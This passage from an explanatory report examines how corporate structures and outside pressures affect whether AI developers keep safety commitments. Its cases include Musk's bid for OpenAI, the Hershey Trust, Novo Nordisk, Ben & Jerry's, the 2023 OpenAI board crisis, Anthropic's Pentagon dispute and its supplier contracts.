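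The researchers estimated that these boards reduced the returns of shareholders in target companies by 8% to 10% over the nine months after a bid, mainly because companies that stayed independent seldom made up for the premium they had refused.

The law professor Lynn Stout objected that a study of companies already facing a bid misses benefits that come before the bid. Engineers and suppliers may commit more to a company if they don't expect a new owner to break its promises. Cremers, Litov and Sepe (2017) later found that companies tended to become more valuable after adopting a staggered board, especially if research was important to them. But companies choose when to adopt one, so the board may not have caused the rise. Other researchers have found no clear effect in either direction.

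Stout's point applies well to AI developers, since safety researchers might not join a company that a less careful rival could buy next year. A staggered board gives directors time, but it doesn't determine how they use it. Most large American companies have also given up their staggered boards under pressure from shareholders, so a listed developer that wants to keep one should expect to defend it.

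### Musk's bid for OpenAI

In February 2025 a group of investors led by Musk, who was already suing OpenAI, offered $97.4 billion in cash for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled the company. The group included Musk's company xAI. Musk said he would withdraw the offer if the board agreed to preserve the charity's mission and stop converting the business.

The board unanimously refused four days after the offer, and its chairman, Bret Taylor, said that OpenAI was not for sale. Taylor had chaired Twitter's board when Musk bought the company, but this time he had no shareholders expecting a premium. As directors of a nonprofit, the board members served its charitable purpose, so they could reject the money without having to show that the price was too low.

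The bid still put a price on control while OpenAI was planning to restructure, and the nonprofit had to receive fair value for anything it gave up. Press reports had suggested that the nonprofit would get about a quarter of the new company, worth roughly $40 billion at OpenAI's October 2024 valuation. The cash offer was more than twice that amount, so OpenAI would have found a low figure harder to defend to the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

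When the restructuring finished in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the for-profit company, worth around $130 billion. The percentage had hardly changed, so nearly all of the increase in the stake's value came from OpenAI's valuation, which had more than tripled in a year. The Foundation also kept the right to appoint the company's board. Musk's bid may have strengthened the case for keeping that right, but the attorneys general and many campaigners were also pressing for it.

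The OpenAI board's refusal is good evidence that a nonprofit parent can block a buyer whom ordinary directors might have felt bound to accept. It is weaker evidence that the board was protecting the mission, because OpenAI's leaders had strong reasons to keep a hostile competitor from taking over their company. A friendlier buyer who offered to keep the managers and pay them well would have been a harder test of the board's commitment to the mission.

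## Step 5: Who chooses the directors, and whether mission guardians act

OpenAI's nonprofit board could refuse Musk because it controlled the business and had no shareholders of its own. Few mission guardians are in such a strong position. A guardian needs enough power to change a decision, and the people who run it must be willing to use that power for the mission.

### Five levels of power

If a developer's managers want to release a model before the safety team has finished testing it, a guardian's options depend on its powers.

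The weakest power is a right to information. The guardian learns of the plan and can object, or warn the public if its rules allow. This right is of little use if managers decide what is important enough to report. A guardian also needs technical staff, because a trustee can't do much alone with 200 pages of test results two days before a launch.

Consultation goes a little further, since managers must hear the guardian's view before they decide. They can still release the model over the guardian's objection. Unilever had to consult the independent board of Ben & Jerry's on each year's business plan, and B Lab noted that a duty to consult doesn't imply any particular outcome.

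A guardian with a veto over named matters can block a decision, but only if it falls under one of those matters. If the guardian can veto a "new model", managers may avoid the veto by calling the release an upgrade. If they ignore a veto, the guardian has to sue, and it may have only the company's money to do it with.

A guardian that appoints some of the directors has appointees taking part in the board's decisions, but the other directors can outvote them. The appointees also owe their duties to the company, not the guardian, and depend on managers for most of their information.

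A mission guardian's strongest power is to appoint and remove a majority of the board, which can then dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) and the OpenAI Foundation are both meant to work through control of the board. A guardian that can appoint directors but not remove them may have to wait for their terms to end before replacing them.

Even this power can fail if managers influence who joins the guardian or run it themselves, as AkzoNobel's supervisory directors ran its foundation. Guardians who choose their own successors are harder for managers to control, but if they neglect the mission, nobody may have the power to replace them. Staff and investors can also resist, as they did in 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back within days.

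### Hershey

Milton Hershey, the chocolate maker, set up a trust to support a school for children from low-income families. Under its 1909 deed, the trust has a duty to the school, not to the Hershey company's shareholders (Fortune, 2016). By 2002 the trust owned 31% of the company's common shares and controlled 77% of the votes (Convenience Store News, *Hershey Trust Halts Sale*), so no one could buy the company without the trust's consent.

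In July 2002 the trust itself decided to sell. More than half of its $5.4 billion endowment was in Hershey stock, Just Food reported, so a long slump in the chocolate business could have hurt the school. The trust said it explored a sale because of its legal duty to diversify and protect its assets, according to Education Week (2002). The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion. Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes jointly bid about $10.2 billion, according to Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board*.

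About 6,200 people in the town of Hershey worked for the company, and many residents and former pupils opposed the sale. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked the court that oversees charitable trusts in the county to stop it, arguing that a sale would do the town irreparable harm. Judge Warren Morgan issued a temporary injunction in September. The trust appealed, and its lawyer argued that Fisher was exceeding his authority, Fox News reported. But the trustees soon called off the sale and promised not to sell control in future without the court's approval.

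Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, estimated that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion in shareholder wealth. They report that the shares jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the plan and fell to $65 after the trustees gave it up. Their estimate covers only investors' gains and losses, not whatever the town would have lost from a sale. Philanthropy Roundtable, in *Milton Hershey's Trust*, accuses the attorney general and the courts of turning trust law upside down. Fisher had argued that the public is the ultimate beneficiary of every charitable trust, which let him consider the town's interests alongside the school's.

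The critics have a fair point about the law. The trustees' mission was to support a school, and selling the company might have served that mission well, so they had not betrayed it. People who expected the trust to keep Hershey independent had misread its purpose. An AI developer's guardian could surprise the public in the same way if its main job is to fund good works from the developer's shares. It could sell those shares to a less careful buyer and still spend the money exactly as its documents require.

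The trust's voting control did keep the company independent when Mondelez, the maker of Oreos, offered about $23 billion in 2016. The trust was in turmoil at the time. Fortune reported that it had fired an executive who pleaded guilty to wire fraud, and then fired its chief compliance officer after his letter about the trust's bitter feuds leaked. One historian of the company thought the turmoil might weaken the trustees' resistance, but Hershey's board unanimously rejected the offer, and Mondelez gave up that August.

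The trust's resistance depended on outside oversight as well as the trustees' convictions. State law would have required the trustees to prove in court that a sale served the charity's best interests, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The attorney general was also investigating the trust and pressing it to reform. A guardian's refusal to sell is more dependable when someone outside can block the sale.

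### Novo Nordisk

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy. Through its investment arm, Novo Holdings, the foundation has about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes. In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing American customers to Eli Lilly, and its shares had fallen by more than half from their 2024 peak. The company replaced its chief executive in August.

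The foundation then disagreed with the board over how many directors to replace. The board wanted to add a few people with new skills while maintaining continuity, but the foundation wanted much wider change, according to Nordic Life Science's *New members elected to Novo Nordisk's Board of Directors*. On October 21, Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that the chair, Helge Lund, the vice chair and five other independent directors would leave. Only the head of Novo Holdings and four directors elected by employees would remain.

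The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) proposed replacements the same day, and shareholders elected its candidate for chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, on November 14. The change took 24 days. It needed no lawsuit, settlement or real campaign for votes, because everyone knew how the vote would end. One observer told Fortune (2025) that he could not recall such a large shake-up at once in nearly 20 years, especially at a company that size.

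The foundation's reasons were commercial. Deccan Herald described a disagreement over strategy as the company tried to revive Wegovy's sales, and Sørensen said the old board had reacted too slowly to changes in the American market. Acting for commercial reasons fit the foundation's purpose, because its goals include providing a stable basis for the company's business, and the company's profits help pay for the foundation's grants to science and medicine.

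So the foundation behaved much like an impatient investor, but with far more power. Suppose an AI developer's guardian also depended on the company's profits, and the company fell behind after holding back a dangerous model. The guardian could replace the cautious directors within a month, and outside shareholders could not stop it.

Sørensen also had close ties to both organizations. He had been Novo Nordisk's chief executive until 2016 and chaired the foundation when it chose him to chair the company. According to Novo Holdings, he handed over its chair, which he had held since 2018, to Lars Green and planned to lead Novo Nordisk's board for a limited period. His experience was useful in a commercial crisis, but a guardian whose chair also leads the company's board would find it hard to judge that board independently.

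### Research on foundation-owned companies

Foundations are the controlling owners of many large Danish companies, including the brewer Carlsberg. Such ownership is rare in the United States, partly because tax rules since 1969 have generally stopped private foundations from holding more than 20% of a business. Most of the evidence on it therefore comes from Northern Europe.

In *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996), the Danish economist Steen Thomsen compared Denmark's 300 largest companies between 1982 and 1992 and found that those owned by foundations did about as well as the others. Economists might expect foundation-owned companies to do badly, since no one at the foundation gets rich if the company does well.

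Foundation-owned companies also last longer. Thomsen and colleagues estimate that about 60% of those in Denmark survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of other companies. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies borrow less and replace their managers less often. Stable management could help a developer keep a promise whose benefits take years to appear, but it could also mean that a foundation tolerates weak managers for too long.

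Henry Hansmann and Thomsen studied why some foundations are better owners than others. Their 2013 paper, *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, used data on 113 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008. They measured how separate each foundation's leadership was from its company's, for example whether the same people sat on both boards. Companies performed better when the two leaderships were more separate.

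Hansmann and Thomsen's explanation is that distance makes a foundation's board see the company roughly as an outside investor would, focusing on its profitability. Separate boards should make it easier for a mission guardian to challenge managers, but a guardian that judges the company by its profits may challenge them for being too cautious.

Selection bias limits what these studies can prove. Founders usually give a foundation a company that has already succeeded, so the weakest businesses never enter the sample. Survival figures also overstate how well foundation-owned companies do, because many foundations can't easily sell them. A start-up that a competitor buys at a high price may count as having disappeared, even though its owners did well. Good performance may also keep the foundation's and company's boards separate, since a foundation can get more involved in the company's board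 when the company struggles, as happened at Novo Nordisk.

The studies are good evidence that a company can stay competitive for decades without ordinary owners. They do not measure whether foundations made companies give up profit to protect the public, which a safety commitment may require.

### Ben & Jerry's

The independent board of Ben & Jerry's got all its powers from the contract under which Unilever bought the company in 2000, rather than from shares. The terms are public because Cohen (2022) filed the agreement in court as part of *Declaration of Ben Cohen*.

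On paper, the board was strong. Seven of its 11 members were independent directors who chose their own successors. Unilever had to elect those successors and could remove an independent director only if a majority of the seven asked it to. The board had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could block new products, changes to ingredients, marketing and uses of the trademark if a majority reasonably found that they would damage the brand.

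Unilever kept control of the business itself. It had the final say on the annual plan and ran finance and operations. It also appointed, paid and dismissed the chief executive, after consulting a committee of the board in good faith. So although the independent directors were a majority, they could not hire or fire the chief executive, which is usually the most useful power a majority has.

The arrangement caused little public conflict until 2021, when Ben & Jerry's said it would end sales in the West Bank because of Israel's occupation. The Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, sued, and so did a group of Unilever's investors, who said the company had misled them about the decision. In 2022 Unilever sold the Israeli business to Zinger, who could keep selling in the West Bank. The pressure came through the parent company, whose shareholders had never agreed to put the mission first.

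Fortune (2022) reported that the board voted 5–2 to sue Unilever, with the two Unilever appointees opposed. A judge declined to stop the sale to Zinger, and the two sides settled that December, leaving the sale in place. Unilever agreed to payments that included $2 million a year to support Palestinian almond farmers, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026).

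In a December 2025 letter, published as Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), the independent directors wrote that Unilever had frozen their pay after the dispute over the Israeli business. They also wrote that it had refused to let them audit its support for social causes, although the contract gave them that right. By their account, Unilever also refused to approve a donation to a medical charity for Palestinians, but relented in 2023 when it learned that the board was preparing to go to court. The directors are parties to the dispute, so their account should be read with some caution.

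Ben & Jerry's filed a second lawsuit in November 2024, accusing Unilever of censoring its statements, including calls for a ceasefire in Gaza. It argued that Unilever had not stayed neutral on other conflicts, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine (Fortune, 2024). In March 2025 Unilever moved to replace the chief executive, David Stever, on four days' notice, according to the directors' letter. The directors say Unilever punished him for supporting the board. Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's and says Stever resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

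Jerry Greenfield resigned in protest that September, after 47 years. In December Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company, which now owns Ben & Jerry's. Unilever kept 19.9% of Magnum, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026).

The new owner could not simply dismiss the independent directors, so it changed the rules on who could serve. A retroactive nine-year term limit forced out three of them, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January 2026, six of the eight board members had left, and the remaining two had links to Magnum and Unilever, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

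Nine-year limits are common for independent directors, and a board that chooses its own members needs some outside check. In a September 2026 court filing, Magnum accused Mittal of fostering a toxic culture and appointing friends to the board. It also alleged that she had steered about $350,000 from the Ben & Jerry's Foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyer called the claims intimidation over her support for Palestinian rights, and she has sued for defamation, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Whether or not the accusations are true, the retroactive limit let an owner remove directors whom the contract had protected.

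In August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims against Unilever and part of an eighth. He ruled that the independent directors and the foundation had no right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. He wrote that the board's powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively" and did not include suing for the company. The directors could still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over the missed payments. Magnum replaced Unilever as the main defendant.

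The contract largely explains this result. It let individual directors enforce the clauses on appointing and removing directors. It also let two named people jointly enforce some promises to employees, with Unilever paying their reasonable legal costs. But it gave no director a personal right to enforce the clauses on the social mission. That right belonged to Ben & Jerry's, and the independent directors could not sue the company's owner in the company's name.

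Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signaled that it would replace its foundation entirely. Cohen argued that the company had added the directors improperly, according to *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). A spokesperson said the appointments followed the merger agreement. The new directors have experience in areas such as civil rights and environmental justice, according to *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026). They may be committed to the mission, but they know how the owner dealt with their predecessors.

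The foundation had warned in July that it could not continue without its funding, while Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to providing money (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). By December the foundation was planning to close by the end of the year. Magnum disputes the foundation's account (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*). The 2000 contract had made this dispute possible by letting Unilever end the contributions after the first ten years if the foundation's work was no longer "reasonably acceptable" to Unilever.

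Ben & Jerry's still campaigns on issues such as support for refugees, and its sales grew by about 9% in the first nine months of 2026. Its dispute with Magnum has not obviously hurt the business, so customers have given Magnum little commercial reason to back down.

### A checklist for reading a guardian's documents

A guardian's powers may be spread across a charter, a trust agreement, bylaws and contracts with investors. These six questions help show whether the guardian could make a developer keep a safety commitment.

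1. Who appoints its members? Check whether managers or investors can nominate or reject candidates, and whether members may own the company's stock. If members choose their own successors, look for an outsider, such as a court, who can step in when they neglect their job.

2. Who can remove them? Look beyond the removal clause to term limits, codes of conduct and eligibility rules. If the company can rewrite any of these alone, it may not need a right of removal.

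3. What must the company tell it, and when? A guardian needs safety results before a release, direct access to the people who produced them, and its own experts. A yearly summary from the chief executive would arrive too late to change most decisions.

4. What can it stop? Find the exact list of decisions and see how the documents define a word such as "release". Then find out whether the guardian can dismiss the chief executive or replace a majority of the board, how quickly it can do so, and whether it can sue in its own name.

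5. Who pays for it? The safest answer is a fixed budget or endowment that the company can't withhold, with enough for lawyers in a long dispute. If the money comes from dividends or shares in the company, the guardian may lose income when it insists on caution.

6. Who can dissolve it or reduce its powers? Look for a shareholder vote that can end the arrangement, an expiry date, and any right of the guardian to veto amendments. The documents should also cover a merger or spin-off, because a new owner may not feel bound by what the old one promised.

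## Pressure that needs no vote: staff, funders, suppliers and governments

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit could dismiss the chief executive and choose its own successors without a vote by investors. It dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday. By the following Tuesday night, he was set to return and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving, although no court, regulator or shareholder had overruled them.

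### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked for the company. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were not employees and held no shares in it. OpenAI had warned investors that its mission came before their profits and that they might never see a return. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and supplied the computing power, but it couldn't appoint a director.

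In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever testified that before the dismissal he had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Much of his material came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year.

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the four directors told Altman by video call that he was fired. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). They made Murati interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening, and three senior researchers resigned after him.

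Staff and investors spent Saturday asking for a reason. Chief operating officer Brad Lightcap told employees that the decision had nothing to do with wrongdoing or the company's finances, safety or security. He called it a breakdown in communication. Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital were among those pressing for Altman's return. According to Sutskever's testimony, the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic that weekend, but the companies did not merge.

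Altman went to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the two sides could not agree on who should sit on the board. The directors then replaced Murati, who wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday employees published a letter threatening to join that team unless the whole board resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone at OpenAI. About 500 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed when the letter became public, and more than 700 had signed by evening. Sutskever signed too, and said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

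OpenAI announced late on Tuesday that Altman would return. The new board was Twitter's former chairman Bret Taylor, the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay. In return for the other directors leaving, Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats and the company agreed to an outside investigation. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigation ended.

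### Why the board gave way

Microsoft's job offer did the most to weaken the board's position. The directors could still have refused to reinstate Altman, but they might then have controlled a company with almost no researchers. Those researchers would have built similar models at Microsoft, which had a license to OpenAI's technology and no board charged with protecting a mission. A director who cared only about safety could reasonably have decided that refusing would make things worse.

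Employees also had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI was about to let them sell shares to investors led by Thrive at an $86 billion valuation, roughly triple the figure from earlier that year. Press reports put the sale at about $1 billion, or an average of $1.3 million per employee. Altman's removal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned. But money can't explain everything, because Brockman and the three researchers quit on Friday night, before anyone had offered to replace what they might lose.

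Employees revolted partly out of loyalty to Altman, though the number of signatures probably exaggerates how loyal they were. Toner said in 2024 that employees had come to believe the company would collapse without him, and that some feared he would retaliate against anyone who didn't support him. Once most of the staff had signed, the rest had little to gain by refusing.

The board's poor explanation best accounts for how quickly it lost. It gave employees one vague sentence, and even the executives it had left in charge could not get more. Sutskever testified that he had not expected staff to feel strongly either way, and that inexperienced directors had rushed the process. Employees stood to lose their colleagues and a large payout, and they had no reason to think the board was protecting anything important.

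Stokel-Walker notes that the later investigation found the dismissal was prompted by a breakdown in trust, not a concern about AI safety. Employees therefore never had to choose between their shares and a safety commitment. More of them might have supported the board if it had published evidence that Altman was hiding failed safety tests, but it would still have had to deal with Microsoft's offer. A board that expects this kind of fight needs to prepare its evidence, choose a replacement chief executive and secure the support of senior researchers before it acts.

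### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A government can punish a developer without the support of anyone inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarizes the appeals court's account, in which Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

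In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into the Pentagon's AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and demanded that the company accept the term by February 27. Anthropic refused on February 26.

On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a supply-chain risk, a finding that allows the government to exclude a supplier on security grounds. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. Some of Anthropic's investors reportedly urged it to calm the dispute, but the company went to court.

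Anthropic challenged two parallel sets of measures in two courts, with opposite results. On August 27 a federal judge in California called the government's actions illegal and baseless, the Associated Press reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The judge barred the administration from enforcing them because they unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

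The second case concerned the Pentagon's power to exclude Claude under a 2018 procurement security law. On September 25 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion 2–1. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that Claude posed a security risk of the kind the law covers.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13. It argued that the panel had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that Hegseth had denied it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed panels that sided with the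 executive in three major cases since 2018.

The August ruling came six months after the refusal, when the 180 days for removing Claude had nearly run out. A developer in this position has to survive without the customer while it waits for a ruling, and the customer may have moved to a rival by the time the developer wins.

### What the refusal cost

No reliable estimate of the total cost exists. The Pentagon contract that Anthropic won in 2025 was worth at most $200 million, or about 1% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The indirect costs could be much larger. After the September ruling, lawyers advised government contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor might stop using them even for non-military work, because that is simpler than keeping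 two systems apart.

According to Nolan, Anthropic has also told investors that customers may demand extra contractual protections because of the dispute. It expects that its views on safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts or staff visa decisions. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company plans to continue its political advocacy anyway.

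Yet the dispute did not stop Anthropic from growing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was up 1,300% on a year earlier, to $16.3 billion. It might have grown faster without the dispute, but it could clearly afford to refuse. The commitment was also unusually easy to keep in one respect, because Anthropic had publicly stated two specific limits and any retreat would have been obvious to its staff and customers.

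Anthropic's refusal is the best evidence so far that an AI developer will keep a safety commitment when a powerful customer retaliates. But Anthropic's leaders wanted to keep the commitment, so the Long-Term Benefit Trust never had to make them. The directors were allowed to refuse, and probably would have been at an ordinary company too. Refusing would have been much harder if the Pentagon had provided a third of Anthropic's revenue or supplied its chips.

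### Suppliers that are also shareholders

Anthropic depends far more on the companies that supply its computing power. On November 10, 2026, it reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the 12 months after September 30, or nearly $6 billion a month, which is slightly more than the company earned per month in the third quarter. From October 2027 to the end of 2030, the obligations average about $117 billion a year.

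Anthropic must pay much of this whether or not it uses the capacity. Zinner (2026) explains in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that the company can end its main agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the breach. By contrast, many of Anthropic's own customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice, and about 80% of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay according to use, Kahn reported.

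If Anthropic holds back a model, it loses the sales but still owes most of the computing bill, so delay is more expensive for it than for a company whose costs fall when it sells less. It could use the spare capacity for safety research or older models, but only the older models would bring in money.

Several suppliers also finance Anthropic. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic stock alongside the public offering. After those sales, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%. Their shares carry no vote on general matters, so the financing agreements matter more than the shares. The table gives the main terms from Zinner and from two articles on the filing, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) and *Amazon,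 Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

| Supplier | What Anthropic has agreed to pay | Further money available to Anthropic | Main condition on that money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion by July 2033 | Up to $10 billion | Revenue targets and terms in other computing contracts |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | Up to $15 billion | $5 billion at a time, as computing capacity reaches set levels |
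| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion by May 2033 | – | – |
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion in equipment leases | Up to $42 billion in loans | Only for rent on Broadcom's equipment |
| AMD | – | Up to $2.5 billion in share purchases | Delivery and use of AMD's chips |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | – | – |

A dash means the articles give no figure.

Google's condition has the clearest connection to a safety commitment. If Anthropic withheld its best model and its revenue over the preceding 12 months fell below the target, Google could defer the money without a vote or any public statement about safety. Anthropic says it has always exceeded the targets, but it blacked out the figures in the published contract, so outsiders can't tell how long it could withhold a model before missing one.

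Anthropic can use the Broadcom loans only for Broadcom's own rent, not for salaries or other bills during a delay. The loans carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic borrows while in breach of certain terms, and the interest is added to the debt. At 9%, a $10 billion loan would grow to about $13 billion in three years.

SpaceXAI, the AI business of Musk's company SpaceX, has the simplest way to put pressure on Anthropic, which is to stop supplying it with computing capacity. Anthropic will pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered. After the initial terms end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that the supply could end before replacement capacity arrives. Musk is also a competitor, so Anthropic can't assume that SpaceXAI's decision would be purely commercial. But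 the right to cancel would help Anthropic during a voluntary pause, because it could stop paying for capacity it didn't need.

Suppliers would not necessarily want Anthropic to abandon its safety tests. Google would collect its minimum payments during a delay, and its own Gemini models might gain customers, but its Anthropic shares would probably fall. Amazon and Microsoft also earn fees from selling Claude to their cloud customers. Zinner notes that these contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to press Anthropic. The size of the bill creates more dependable pressure, since it affects every decision even if no supplier complains.

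Anthropic has some protection against that bill. It expects to keep about $117 billion from the stock sales, more than enough for the first year's obligations. About $213.8 billion of its commitments are conditional or cancellable, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company planned its purchases around a pessimistic growth forecast, near the tenth percentile, so that it could still pay if demand disappointed. A short delay looks affordable on these numbers, but a long one would be harder, especially if the company had already spent its cash on more capacity.

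### Investors who set conditions

Funders have already used conditional funding to change an AI developer's structure. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion from investors who could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 it agreed to a round of up to $40 billion led by the Japanese group SoftBank, which could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

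OpenAI finished two months before the deadline. The nonprofit kept control, so the investors got less than OpenAI had once planned to give them. But the $20 billion gave the board a strong reason to finish quickly, and the investors could apply that pressure without board seats or a lawsuit. A developer that expects to keep a safety commitment for years should either avoid financing that depends on revenue, launch dates or changes to its governance, or raise enough money beforehand to do without it.

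### Staff paid in shares

AI developers pay many employees partly in stock, which they usually receive in installments over several years. Suppose an engineer expects to receive $300,000 of stock a year. If the share price falls by a quarter, the same shares are worth $225,000. A rival can then offer a new grant worth $300,000, giving the engineer a reason to leave even if nothing else about the job has changed.

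Stock options can lose value even faster. An option to buy shares at $83 is worth little when the market price is $62, and nothing if it expires before the price rises above $83. Recent hires suffer most because they joined when the share price was high, while early employees may still have large gains.

Share prices did fall this sharply in the autumn of 2026. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, leaving it about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Employees at listed chip companies could see the loss immediately. Anthropic listed two weeks after the worst day, and its shares closed above the offer price on November 20, at $88.91, so its staff had not yet experienced a comparable fall as shareholders in a public company.

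With the listing, Anthropic's employees will see every trading day what investors think of the company's decisions. Staff at a private developer may get a reliable price for their shares only when investors buy some, as they were about to at OpenAI in 2023. A delay that threatened a planned sale could then affect everyone at once. In a listed company, the pressure is likely to build more gradually, as each employee compares the falling value of their grant with what competitors are offering.

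A board can respond to a falling share price by granting employees more shares or paying them more in cash. New shares dilute existing investors' stakes, and higher cash pay leaves less money for computing. If directors expect a delay to lower the share price again, they have to consider the cost of retaining researchers as well as the lost sales.

Stock can also keep employees from leaving, because those who leave normally give up the shares they have not yet received. That makes a threat to resign less believable unless another company replaces the money, as Microsoft promised to do in 2023. Stock can also discourage criticism. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents threatened to take back shares that former employees had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists exposed it. Rijo reports that Anthropic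 employees lose a special class of voting stock if they join a competitor, but that stock has no financial value.

Employees can use the same power to defend a commitment. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract. Most of those who signed kept their jobs and shares, and the contract was small for Google, so neither side had much to lose. Staff at a developer with a falling share price might be less willing to defend a delay that would lower the price further. They would be most useful to a cautious board if they had seen the safety evidence and had already sold enough stock to be financially secure.

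## Step 6: How easily a company can drop its own commitments

Employee protests in 2018 led Google to end its Project Maven contract and, that June, to publish a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons. In February 2025, Google removed the list from its website. It didn't need anyone else's consent because the list was only a statement of its own principles.

### Where a company can put a promise

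The table ranks six places for a safety commitment, roughly from the easiest to change to the hardest.

| Place | Who must agree to a change | Who would know |
|---|---|---|
| Blog post or speech | The company's managers | Anyone who kept the old text |
| Board policy | The board | Staff, and outsiders if the company publishes it |
| Contract | The company and the other party | Often only those two |
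| Charter | The board and, normally, holders of a majority of the voting stock | Anyone who checks the state's records; a listed company must also tell shareholders before they vote |
| Trust deed | Whoever the deed names, sometimes including a court | Perhaps only the trustees and the company |
| Agreement with a regulator | The regulator | Usually the public |

The order can change with a company's ownership. A founder who holds most of the votes can pass a charter amendment without outside investors, but can't change a contract unless the other party agrees. But that party may not care about safety. A customer with a contractual right to three months of testing could give it up for a lower price.

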